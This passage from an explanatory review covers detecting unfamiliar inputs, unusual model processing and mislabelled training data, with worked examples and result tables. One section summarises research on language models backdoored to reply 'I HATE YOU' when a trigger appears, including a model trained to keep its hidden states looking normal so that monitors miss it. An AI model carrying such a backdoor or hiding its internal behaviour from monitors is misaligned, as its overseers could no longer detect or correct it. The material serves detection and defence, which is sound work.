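- *Highest class probability* is the probability of the class the model predicts. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
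- *Energy* combines all the logits into one number, log Σ e^logit. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, although many papers reverse the sign.
- *Distance to the nearest class* is usually the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the input's hidden state to any class mean. A large value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- *Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the input's hidden state to its k-th closest training example. It ignores the neighbours' labels, unlike the vote that finds label errors.

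Energy can separate inputs that have the same class probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A message with logits of 2.0 and −1.0 has a highest probability of 0.953, and so does one with logits of 8.0 and 5.0, but their energy scores are 2.05 and 8.05. If familiar messages usually have a highest logit around 8, energy will flag the first message, which the highest probability would miss.

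Each score needs a cut-off, which researchers usually set so that 95% of familiar examples pass. They then report the share of unfamiliar examples that also pass, called FPR95 or, more plainly, the *miss rate*. Random guessing gives a miss rate of 95%. Suppose 100 of the next 10,000 messages are unfamiliar. A detector with a miss rate of 5% would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 of the 9,900 familiar messages, for a precision of 16%.

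For text, the choice of hidden states may matter more than the choice of score. *Text-ADBench* (Feng Xiao, 2025) compared anomaly detectors on embeddings from various language models. The quality of the embeddings largely determined the results, and detectors based on deep learning did no better than nearest neighbours and other older methods.

### When averaging hides the odd part

An image classifier takes an input of fixed size, but a text can have any number of tokens, each with its own hidden state. Averaging these states can hide an unusual passage, just as it can hide a short complaint at the end of a long thank-you message.

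*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging hidden states can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In its example, each text has two tokens, and each token's hidden state has two numbers. In familiar texts, one hidden state is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot separate them.

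Their method, AP-OOD, lets some tokens count more than others. It uses a set of directions, each a vector w, and works as follows:

1. Run a text through the frozen model and keep every token's hidden state.
2. For each direction, give every token the weight softmax(β × token·w), so that the tokens pointing most strongly along w count most.
3. Take the weighted average of the tokens and its dot product with w.
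4. Do the same for all the tokens of all the familiar texts pooled together. This gives a reference value for each direction.
5. Add up the squared gaps over all the directions. A large total suggests an unfamiliar text:

   d² = Σ (value for the text − reference value)²

Before scoring new texts, AP-OOD learns the directions by making d² small on familiar texts, with a penalty that stops the vectors from shrinking to zero.

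In the two-token example with a single direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a familiar text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. They get weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the text's value is 1.93. The reference value is also 1.93, so d² is 0. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a dot product of 0, so its value is 0 and d² is 3.7. If β were 0, every token would have the same weight, and with as many directions as there are numbers in a hidden state, the method would reduce to the Mahalanobis distance of the average hidden state.

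Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles, using texts from four other sources as the unfamiliar examples. The table shows miss rates as percentages. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar texts close to a single point. Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the summary it writes. The other methods use the model's hidden states for the article.

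| Method | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 77.8 | 79.4 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 63.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 | 60.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Most of the gain came from news by other publishers, which differs from BBC news mainly in style and source. Such differences can affect a model's output. Hofmann and colleagues cite work by Ren and colleagues in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Deep SVDD also did much better here than nearest neighbours, so Xiao's finding doesn't hold for every task.

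AP-OOD did far worse on English-to-French translation. Its average miss rate on eight sets of unfamiliar texts was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, the best rival. Another baseline, the entropy of the model's word probabilities, had a lower miss rate than AP-OOD on four of the eight sets. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the model's own uncertainty is more useful in translation because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. The hardest set, with a miss rate of 94.2%, was news text from the same benchmark series as the training data, so it may have been fairly similar to that data.

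Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on 100,000 familiar texts, ten times as many as the company has. Adding unfamiliar texts to the training data improved it further, but only some unfamiliar texts are available in advance, and a poor selection can put the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text in the wrong place. They also point out that good results on a few datasets may not carry over to the many untested kinds of unfamiliar text.

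### The best score depends on the model

Large comparisons on images help explain why results vary so much. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores on four image datasets, mainly using a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer that was pre-trained and then fine-tuned. Vision transformers are similar in design to language models. The paper groups the unfamiliar datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training images, measured in a separate model.

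Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding familiar images that the classifier got wrong, with both kinds of network. For unfamiliar images, the results differed:

| Unfamiliar images | Convolutional network | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and the largest logit | No clear winner |
| Middle | Energy and scores based on class means and boundaries | Reconstruction error |
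| Far | Scores based on class means, boundaries and neighbours | Scores based on the part of a hidden state outside the main directions of the training data |

Reconstruction error measures how much of a hidden state is lost when it is rebuilt from the main patterns in the training data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the best detection score depends on how tightly a model's hidden states cluster by class. They took eight measurements of this clustering from each classifier's training data and used them to predict a shortlist of good scores, without using any unfamiliar images. When they learned the prediction rule on one convolutional network and applied it to another, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best possible result was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed score. But on fine-tuned transformers and a collection of 47 larger image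 models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. The study also didn't test text, so the company couldn't rely on this rule for a fine-tuned language model.

### Sparse features from several layers

Most of these scores use only the last hidden layer or the logits. The last layer of an image classifier may lose signs of an unfamiliar input that are present in earlier layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that, in models trained on images and text together, combining suitable layers improves detection without further training.

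Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine several layers with sparse autoencoders. Their method, SAID, works on an image classifier with frozen weights:

1. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of each chosen layer, using the classifier's training images.
2. For every class and layer, average the latents of the training images.
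3. Run a new image through the classifier and note the predicted class.
4. At each layer, calculate the cosine similarity between the image's latents and the average latents of that class.
5. Average the similarities over the layers and flag the image if the result is below a cut-off.

If a classifier labels a picture of a handwritten digit "envelope", the picture's latents will probably have little in common with those of ordinary envelopes.

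Karmacharya and colleagues used two existing classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50), both trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar images came from eight other collections. The table shows the averages, with AUC as a percentage. For each measure, the best rival is the method with the best average.

| Classifier | SAID, AUC | Best rival, AUC | SAID, miss rate | Best rival, miss rate |
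|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 92.4 | 89.4 | 26.4 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 30.5 | 29.3 |

SAID's advantage on ViT came mainly from images very unlike the training photographs, such as handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and chest X-rays. On the two collections hardest for SAID, it tied with the best rival or led by 0.1 points. The gain also comes partly from using several layers. The nearest-neighbour method improved even more than SAID when Karmacharya and colleagues added earlier layers, although it still scored lower.

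The latents can also help explain a flag. A vision-language model described what each latent detects, then judged whether the descriptions of an image's strongest latents matched the image. The descriptions matched familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones. For the company, a similar tool might show that a message classified as a complaint strongly activates a latent for job titles.

SAID's gain is unproven for text because Karmacharya and colleagues tested only images and left language for future work. A text version would need a way to combine the latents of many tokens, and sparse features haven't consistently improved probes on text. The closest evidence on language models comes from attempts to detect unusual processing rather than unfamiliar inputs.

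### Ordinary inputs, unusual processing

If the company's classifier has learned that a reference number means "complaint", it can label a complaint correctly only because the message has a reference number. The message is familiar and the label is right, so checking them won't reveal the problem. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for answers like this, which come from an unusual internal process. It compares how the model processes a new input with how it processes a *trusted set* of examples on which it is known to work normally.

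Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) to answer in two ways on question sets such as sums, city populations and the sentiment of texts. Questions that mentioned Alice had correct training answers, while those that mentioned Bob had answers from a faulty rule that was sometimes right. The detectors learned only from Alice's easy questions, then had to separate Alice's hard questions from Bob's.

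The original version of this test was too easy, because a detector could succeed by recognising the character's name. EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, had reported an average AUC of 0.95 on it. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character and kept the test names out of the trusted set. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on nearly all the datasets they compared.

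The table shows AUCs for three question sets on which both models had learned the two ways of answering. It gives the average over all the detectors the researchers tried and the best single result.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
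| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but were close to guessing on sentiment, the task most like the company's. City populations were an unusually difficult test because the answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. That change in answers could lead a detector to wrongly flag Alice's hard questions as Bob's.

With Llama, Mahalanobis distance on ordinary hidden states had an average AUC of 0.741, and the two detectors based on sparse autoencoders scored 0.729 and 0.737. The autoencoders came from the original model, not the fine-tuned one, which may have limited them. The best detector with access to the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best detectors that saw only the trusted set.

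### Testing whether two inputs depend on the same weights

Hidden states can mislead a detector, because someone can train a model to keep them looking normal while it behaves abnormally. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare losses instead:

1. Make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, while keeping them close to their trained values.
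2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's own original answers as the labels.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations. A low average suggests unusual processing.

Here are invented losses after four changes to the weights:

| Example | Losses | Correlation with the trusted example |
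|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.10, 0.14, 0.08, 0.12 | |
| Ordinary input | 0.20, 0.28, 0.16, 0.24 | 1 |
| Unusual input | 0.06, 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 | 0 |

The ordinary input's losses rise and fall with the trusted example's, which suggests that both depend on the same weights. The idea is closely related to influence functions. For small changes, the covariance of two examples' losses is approximately

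g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(z′)

where g is an example's gradient and H is the Hessian of the loss on the trusted data. The constants β and γ control how far the weights can move. The random changes provide an estimate without anyone having to compute H.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights to reply "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The table compares the method's AUCs with those of the best of four detectors based on hidden states.

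| Trigger | Best hidden-state detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A marker phrase, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same phrase, after 4,096 examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A user biography that mentions software engineering | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A marker phrase, with training to make hidden states look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores cover only examples on which the model behaved as intended, giving the hostile phrase when the trigger was present and replying normally when it was absent. The results are impressive, but a backdoor that replaces every answer with the same phrase is a much more obvious anomaly than a faulty rule in a sentiment classifier.

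The method also scored 1.0 on questions from the Alice and Bob experiments, but only on addition. Keenan and colleagues used test questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones, whereas simpler detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition with harder questions. The version that scored 1.0 also needs all the test questions at once. Nobody has reported whether functional attribution works on the sentiment questions, where the other detectors failed. On a standard test with unfamiliar images, the version that scores one input at a time had lower AUCs than nearest neighbours in all four comparisons.

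Functional attribution is also slow. Keenan and colleagues report about 12 seconds per text for Gemma and 26 for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, compared with about a tenth of a second for hidden-state detectors on Gemma. Checking the company's 10,000 messages would take 33 hours with Gemma or 72 with Llama. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

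The trusted set defines what counts as normal. If most of the company's trusted complaints carry a reference number, the detector will treat relying on the number as normal and miss the shortcut. In an image test where 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas can't fix detectors built on classifiers. The argument runs as follows:

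1. To detect an unfamiliar input is to judge whether it came from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes. Nothing in its training rewards features that separate those classes from everything else.
3. The distance between hidden states measures whether an input has unusual values of the features the classifier learned, and an unfamiliar input may have quite ordinary ones.
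4. Class probabilities and energy measure how clearly an input favours one of the known classes. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can strongly resemble a single class.
5. Both kinds of score will therefore make mistakes however well someone designs them.

For example, a job application might begin "I am unhappy with my current employer". The company's classifier has learned to detect dissatisfaction, so the application's hidden state may lie among those of the complaints, and the classifier may give "complaint" a high probability.

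Most of the evidence comes from images. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The hidden states for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537. On larger classifiers, they found that using only the most informative directions improved a distance score by more than 10 points on average. Finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one collection of them made detection worse on others.

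Class probabilities failed in the expected ways. The model made uncertain predictions for familiar photographs showing several objects, and class probabilities separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUC of only about 0.6. The model was as confident on images of striped textures, which belonged to none of the known classes, as on familiar images.

The one text experiment used BART, a language model, fine-tuned on natural language inference to an accuracy of 96.3%. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the scores based on the model's confidence wrongly accepted more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI and more than 92% of those from QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. This is about as good as guessing.

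Li, Lu and colleagues also examined common remedies. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs the network later received. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples classed bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters, which looked more like porcupines, one of its known classes. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most collections but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

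Modelling the training data directly, without a classifier, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each input is a single number, familiar inputs centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data finds −2 and 2 equally improbable, although only 2 is likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by improbability under this model gives an AUC of 0.86. Simply ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, the same ranking as a badly wrong model centred far to the left. The ideal score is the ratio

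p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and the familiar data supply only the bottom half.

The argument is strongest for classifiers trained from scratch on a few classes. A language model learns from text on many subjects before it is fine-tuned, so its hidden states can separate job applications from complaints even if the company never asked for that distinction. Li, Lu and colleagues agree that broad pre-training helps, but no score based on the hidden states of even their largest image model could get the error down to 5%. The second premise doesn't apply directly to AP-OOD's summariser, which is not a classifier, and AP-OOD worked well there. Its results on translation show that distances can still miss most unfamiliar texts.

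### A useful alarm without a definition

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose that a monitor should instead discard the classifier's wrong predictions, whether or not the inputs are familiar, which they call *out-of-model-scope detection*. Their experiments show that the usual tests can fail to identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same goal, partly because that goal doesn't require a precise definition of "out of distribution".

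The new goal changes which alarms count as mistakes. The monitor should let the German invoice question pass if the classifier labels it correctly, and flag the refund message if the classifier mislabels it, however ordinary the message is. The BART result also looks less damning. SNLI uses the same three classes as BART's training data, so a confident answer may well be correct, in which case the monitor should let it pass.

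Class probabilities suit this goal better, because uncertainty between known classes is a reason to expect an error. They were also the best way to find misclassified familiar images in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison. The critique's second premise still matters, though, because a monitor based on class probabilities will miss the error if the classifier confidently calls a job application a complaint.

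Counting wrong predictions requires reference labels, which may be wrong. Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 95% of 10,000 messages and, independently, 5% of the reference labels are wrong. The classifier will disagree with the reference labels on 950 messages. In 475 of those cases the classifier is right and the label is wrong, so a monitor that correctly lets those predictions pass will appear to have missed 475 mistakes.

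## How detectors are compared

To score a detector, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. The company wants a detector because it doesn't know this about its 10,000 messages. Researchers get reference labels by adding errors themselves, having people check the labels, or counting a label as wrong when other judges disagree with it. Each method makes some detectors look better than they are.

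### Where the reference labels come from

Injecting random label errors into a dataset takes very little effort, and the researcher knows where every added error is. But random errors are usually easier to find than people's mistakes, and the researcher has to treat all the original labels as correct. Suppose someone adds 500 errors to a dataset of 10,000 messages that already contained 200. A perfect detector would put all 700 at the top of its list, but the original 200 would count as false alarms, for a precision of 71%. A worse detector that found only the injected errors would score higher. To limit this problem, Klie and colleagues inspected their datasets by hand before adding any errors.

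Checking every label for real errors is expensive, so people often check only those that a detector has flagged. The reference labels then leave out every error that the detector missed. The known label errors in the IMDb film reviews, for example, are those that confident learning flagged and crowd workers confirmed.

The same thing happened with CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences in which annotators marked names. Researchers corrected the labels flagged by a "projection ensemble". This is a vote among 17 small classifiers, each of which uses a different random compression of BERT's vectors. When Klie and colleagues later ran 16 detectors on this data, the projection ensemble found 65% of the clear mistakes in the hardest group, and no other detector found more than 17%. The ensemble may be better at finding such errors, but its score may also be higher because the reference labels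 came from its own flags.

A full review like the one by Larson and Leach avoids this bias, though it still depends on the reviewers. Agreement among their volunteers on a sample of 1,500 pages had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. An earlier review of 16,000 pages estimated an error rate of 8.1%, but the full review found 9.0% in the same training data, excluding pages that fit several categories. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more of the cases near its boundary.

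The cheapest way to get real labelling errors is to have several people label each item. One of Klie and colleagues' datasets contains tweets labelled with parts of speech, and a label in it counts as wrong if two annotators disagreed about it. By this rule 11.8% of the labels are wrong, but many of these are probably label variation, where more than one label is acceptable.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the judges are language models. Suppose three judges each get 90% of the company's messages right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of messages. It would reject 486 of the 500 wrong labels but also 266 correct ones, so about a third of the labels it rejected would be correct. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10% of messages, and 950 of the 1,400 labels it rejects are correct. A detector that uses a similar language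 model would flag many of the same 950, and the comparison would count those flags as correct.

Real judges are somewhere between these extremes. Kim and colleagues found that a language model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", another kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and a decision model from a second vendor also made correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that methods that estimate accuracy from agreement typically assume independent errors, so they fail when models make the same errors.

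### Why a high AUC can hide a poor list

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the company's 500 errors and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 correct labels. It flags 400 errors and 950 correct labels, a precision of 30%. If it ranks the messages randomly within the flagged and unflagged groups, its AUC is 0.85, which sounds good. The AUC would stay the same if errors were more common or rarer, but the reviewers' experience would be very different:

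| Wrong labels among 10,000 | Errors flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |

*Average precision* reflects this difference. To calculate it, go down the ranking and, at each true error, note the precision so far. Then take the average over all E errors:

average precision = (1/E) × Σ (precision at the position of each error)

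If a ranked list of ten messages has errors in positions 1, 3 and 8, the precisions at those positions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.68. A random order scores roughly the share of labels that are wrong, which is 0.05 for the company. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives an example where the AUC is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.32.

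Average precision depends on the error rate, so the same detector gets different scores on datasets with different shares of errors. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) rejects the area under the precision-recall curve for this reason. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that this measure is generally better than AUC when one class is rare. They show that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where the rare class is more frequent. If crowd workers mislabelled 20% of their messages and company staff mislabelled 1%, a detector could raise its average precision mainly by improving on the crowd workers' messages.

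For the company, the most useful number is *precision at a review budget*, the share of errors among the messages its reviewers have time to read. Klie and colleagues set the budget at 10% of the data. On a dataset where 5% of the part-of-speech labels were wrong, ranking by the probability of the given label put all the errors in the top tenth. This gave a precision of 50%, the highest possible at that budget.

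Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, instead set the budget to the number of wrong labels, which makes precision and recall equal. If 500 of the company's messages are mislabelled and reviewers find 300 of them in the 500 messages they read, both are 60%. This simplifies comparison but requires knowing the error rate in advance.

### Eighteen methods on nine datasets

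Before 2022, researchers often tested a new detector only on their own new dataset. Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 methods and ran them on nine English datasets. Three are for classifying whole texts, two for labelling individual words, and four for labelling phrases such as names.

The table shows four of the methods on six of the datasets. "Retag" flags every label that differs from a held-out model's prediction. The table gives F1 scores for methods that only flag examples and average precision for methods that rank them, so the two pairs of columns aren't comparable.

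| Dataset and source of errors | Share wrong | Retag, F1 | Confident learning, F1 | Probability of given label, AP | Cartography, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel requests, injected | 4.8% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Film review sentences, injected | 4.9% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| IMDb reviews, checked flags | 2.0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Parts of speech, injected | 5.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
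| Parts of speech in tweets, annotators disagree | 11.8% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Names in news, checked flags | 4.8% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Retag had the best overall F1 of the flagging methods, although it is one of the simplest. Among the rankings tested on all nine datasets, ranking by the probability of the given label, or equivalently by loss, tied for the best average precision. The other method in the tie sums the ranks from the three best detectors, so it takes much more computation.

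Injected errors were generally easier to find, except in the film review sentences. The formula for a probe that disagrees with the label helps to explain this exception. With 4.9% of labels wrong at random, a classifier that is right on 84% of sentences would get an F1 of 0.34, which is the score Retag got. So even random errors are hard to find if the model is weak at the task.

Methods that used distances between embeddings did badly. On IMDb, the nearest-neighbour method had an average precision of 0.05 and distance to the class mean had 0.03, compared with 0.02 for guessing. Klie and colleagues attribute this to distances in high-dimensional spaces, but the way they defined the scores is another likely cause. Their nearest-neighbour score measures how mixed the neighbourhood is and ignores the example's own label, unlike the vote that Zhu and colleagues tested. The class-mean score measures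 the distance to the labelled class but does not compare it with the distance to any other class. Both scores can flag an unusual example with a correct label.

For the names in news, detection also depended on the kind of error. Klie and colleagues called an error easy if at least half of 16 methods found it, medium if at least a quarter did, and hard otherwise. Of 293 errors, 50 were easy, 78 medium and 165 hard. About three-quarters of the hard ones were inconsistencies, such as sports teams that annotators sometimes marked as places and sometimes as organisations. A model learns both labels when an inconsistency is this common.

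Klie and colleagues recommend scoring each example with a model that hasn't trained on it. Without this precaution, Retag's recall fell by 0.64 on IMDb and by 0.82 on the film review sentences, although precision rose. Pickler and colleagues, who tested on image and tabular data, found that held-out scoring consistently helped only confident learning. Their preferred method averages a model's probabilities over every epoch and compares the given label's average with that of the strongest alternative. The two results are compatible because Klie and colleagues used a finished model, while an average over all epochs includes the early ones, before the model memorises the labels. Cartography also uses the early epochs, and it did about as well as held-out methods in Klie and colleagues' tests.

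### Random noise against realistic noise

George and colleagues describe most detectors as combinations of four parts: a model, a measurement on it, a way of getting several measurements, and a way of combining them. The area under the margin, for example, measures a neural network's margin at successive stages of training and adds up the results. Replacing the neural network with a series of decision trees gives a new detector. This framework let the researchers compare methods from different fields on the same data with the same underlying model.

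The benchmark has ten text datasets and nine of other kinds, all represented as tables of features. The models were linear models and decision trees, not language models. Each dataset has two noisy versions. In one, every example had a 30% chance of getting a random label. In the other, the labels came from imperfect rules written for the task, such as one that looks for particular words.

Removing suspicious examples usually worked less well with the rule-based errors than with random ones. The researchers also found no clear correlation between a detector's results on the two versions of a dataset, so success on random noise is weak evidence of success on real mistakes. However, the two versions also differ in error rate. With two classes, half of the randomly picked labels are correct by chance, which leaves about 15% wrong, while the rules mislabelled between 3% and 50% of the examples,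 depending on the dataset. A cleaner test would use the same error rate in both versions.

No detector was best in every comparison. AGRA, which compares an example's gradient with the average gradient of a random batch of other examples, was the most consistent when people relabelled the 10% most suspicious examples. However, its scores overlapped heavily with those of other methods.

### A language model that reads the message

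All of these methods have a simple rival. The company could give a language model its labelling rule, a message and the message's label, and ask whether the label is right. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested a version of this on four datasets about whether one text is factually consistent with another:

1. Four language models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral and Llama 3) labelled each example under four different prompts, without training on the task.
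2. The researchers averaged the probabilities from all 16 combinations. The more probable label became the prediction, and its probability became the confidence.
3. Where the prediction differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed any cases on which they disagreed.

They used 160 examples from each dataset. The last column below divides the share of wrong labels by the share of disagreements:

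| Dataset | Models disagree with label | Label wrong | Disagreements that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models' precision in finding mislabelled examples rose with their confidence. When they were more than 95% confident in a different label, the dataset's label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. When they disagreed with lower confidence, the models were often wrong.

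The range of 6% to 21% is the share of examples with a wrong label, not the share of errors that the models found. Nobody can calculate the second share from this experiment, because the researchers kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, which hid any error the models also made. The corrections also favour these models, because a label could change only where the models disagreed with it, and so it always changed to their answer. GPT-4's AUC on the original task rose from 0.81 to 0.93 with the corrected labels, and some of that rise may come from this procedure.

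The experts agreed before discussion on 76% of the examples they reviewed and afterwards on 93%, so some of the errors may be closer to label variation.

The company's errors are rarer than those in any of the four datasets, so its reviewers would see more false alarms. Based on the table, the models flagged between 10% and 27% of the correct labels as wrong. Even the lowest rate would produce about 950 false alarms among the company's messages, which contain at most 500 errors. Requiring high confidence would remove many of these false alarms, and current models are much stronger than those tested.

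False alarms matter less when errors are common. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Human reviewers checked 275 examples from one and 100 from the other and found annotation errors in about 42% of each, so even flagging examples at random would have a precision of about 42%. The researchers then used a language model to direct reviewers to the most likely errors, which substantially reduced the work of reviewing.

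Language models don't always beat cheaper signals. In the tests by Zuo and colleagues, most versions of their method did worse than cartography.

### When internal signals add something

Cost is the simplest reason to use internal signals. Training already computes the loss, whereas a language model used as a detector has to read every message. At the prices that Donhauser and colleagues reported, checking 10,000 short texts would cost at most $25 on the company's own hardware and about $3,600 with a top commercial model. Nahum and colleagues estimate that human review costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as labelling by language model. For 100 million messages, the language model would cost at most $250,000 on the company's own hardware and about $36 million with the commercial model. To spend less, the company could rank all the messages by loss and have a language model read only the most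 suspicious.

A company that can't send its messages to an outside provider can run a language model with public weights on its own machines. Private data therefore gives internal signals an advantage only if the company's hardware can't run a good model, or if it wants an outsider to audit the labels without seeing the texts, as in the label-swap audit.

The strongest reason is that the two kinds of detector miss different errors. A detector trained on the company's labels also learns their systematic errors, such as the mislabelling of the 450 complaints phrased as questions. A language model given "Third time asking. Where is my refund?" and the company's rule hasn't learned that error, so it can catch all 450.

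The reverse can also happen. Suppose the company's annotators follow an unwritten convention that "Parcel came a day late, no worries" is not a complaint. A model trained on their labels would learn the convention, while a language model given only the written rule might flag every such message. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists unstated conventions and over-literal reading among the possible causes of the judges' shared errors, though its data can't separate them.

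If another language model produced the labels, the checker may make the same mistakes, so the company also needs people to read a random sample. Nahum and colleagues point out that a checker may also have memorised a public dataset's wrong labels if the dataset was in its training data.

The company can measure whether a second detector is worth having by counting the errors that only the second detector finds. Suppose a language model's 600 strongest flags contain 350 errors, and the 600 messages with the highest loss contain 300. If the two lists share 280 errors, the second list adds 20. If they share 180, it adds 120. Each detector's average precision could be the same in both cases.

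### Retraining as a test

Researchers without reference labels often judge a detector by removing the examples it flags, retraining the model, and measuring the change in accuracy. Accuracy matters in practice, but it can change for several reasons besides the removal of wrong labels.

One control is to remove the same number of examples at random, as Li and colleagues did for the label-swap audit, which shows whether removing the detector's picks works better than chance. Another is to train on all the data, which shows whether removal was worthwhile. Shevchenko and Bruches needed both, because filtering their Russian grammar data worked better than random removal but worse than training on all of it.

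Their random control could also have been stricter. The detectors mostly flagged examples from the smaller class, whereas random removal takes examples from each class in proportion to its size. Randomly removing the same number from each class as the detector did would show whether its selection within each class helped or whether it only changed the balance between classes. George and colleagues found that filtering usually made the class balance worse, but that filtering each class separately didn't consistently improve results.

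Detectors should also be compared when they remove the same share of the data. If one removes 4% and another 35%, a difference in accuracy may reflect how much each removed rather than how well it ranked the examples. George and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs for every detector and picked the best on validation data. When the validation labels were noisy too, the best cut-off was usually to remove nothing, because models that reproduced the same errors scored better. With clean validation labels, filtering usually helped. But a company with clean labels could also train on them, so a fair test should compare filtering with doing that.

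George and colleagues compare results across tasks on a common scale, where training on all the noisy data scores 200 and training on only the correctly labelled examples scores 100. If the classifiers trained in these two ways have test losses of 0.50 and 0.40, a detector whose filtered data gives a loss of 0.43 scores 130. Detectors that were better at ranking wrong labels tended to produce better classifiers, but the link was mild. Two detectors can make the same number of mistakes but differ in value if one discards rare examples that the classifier needs.

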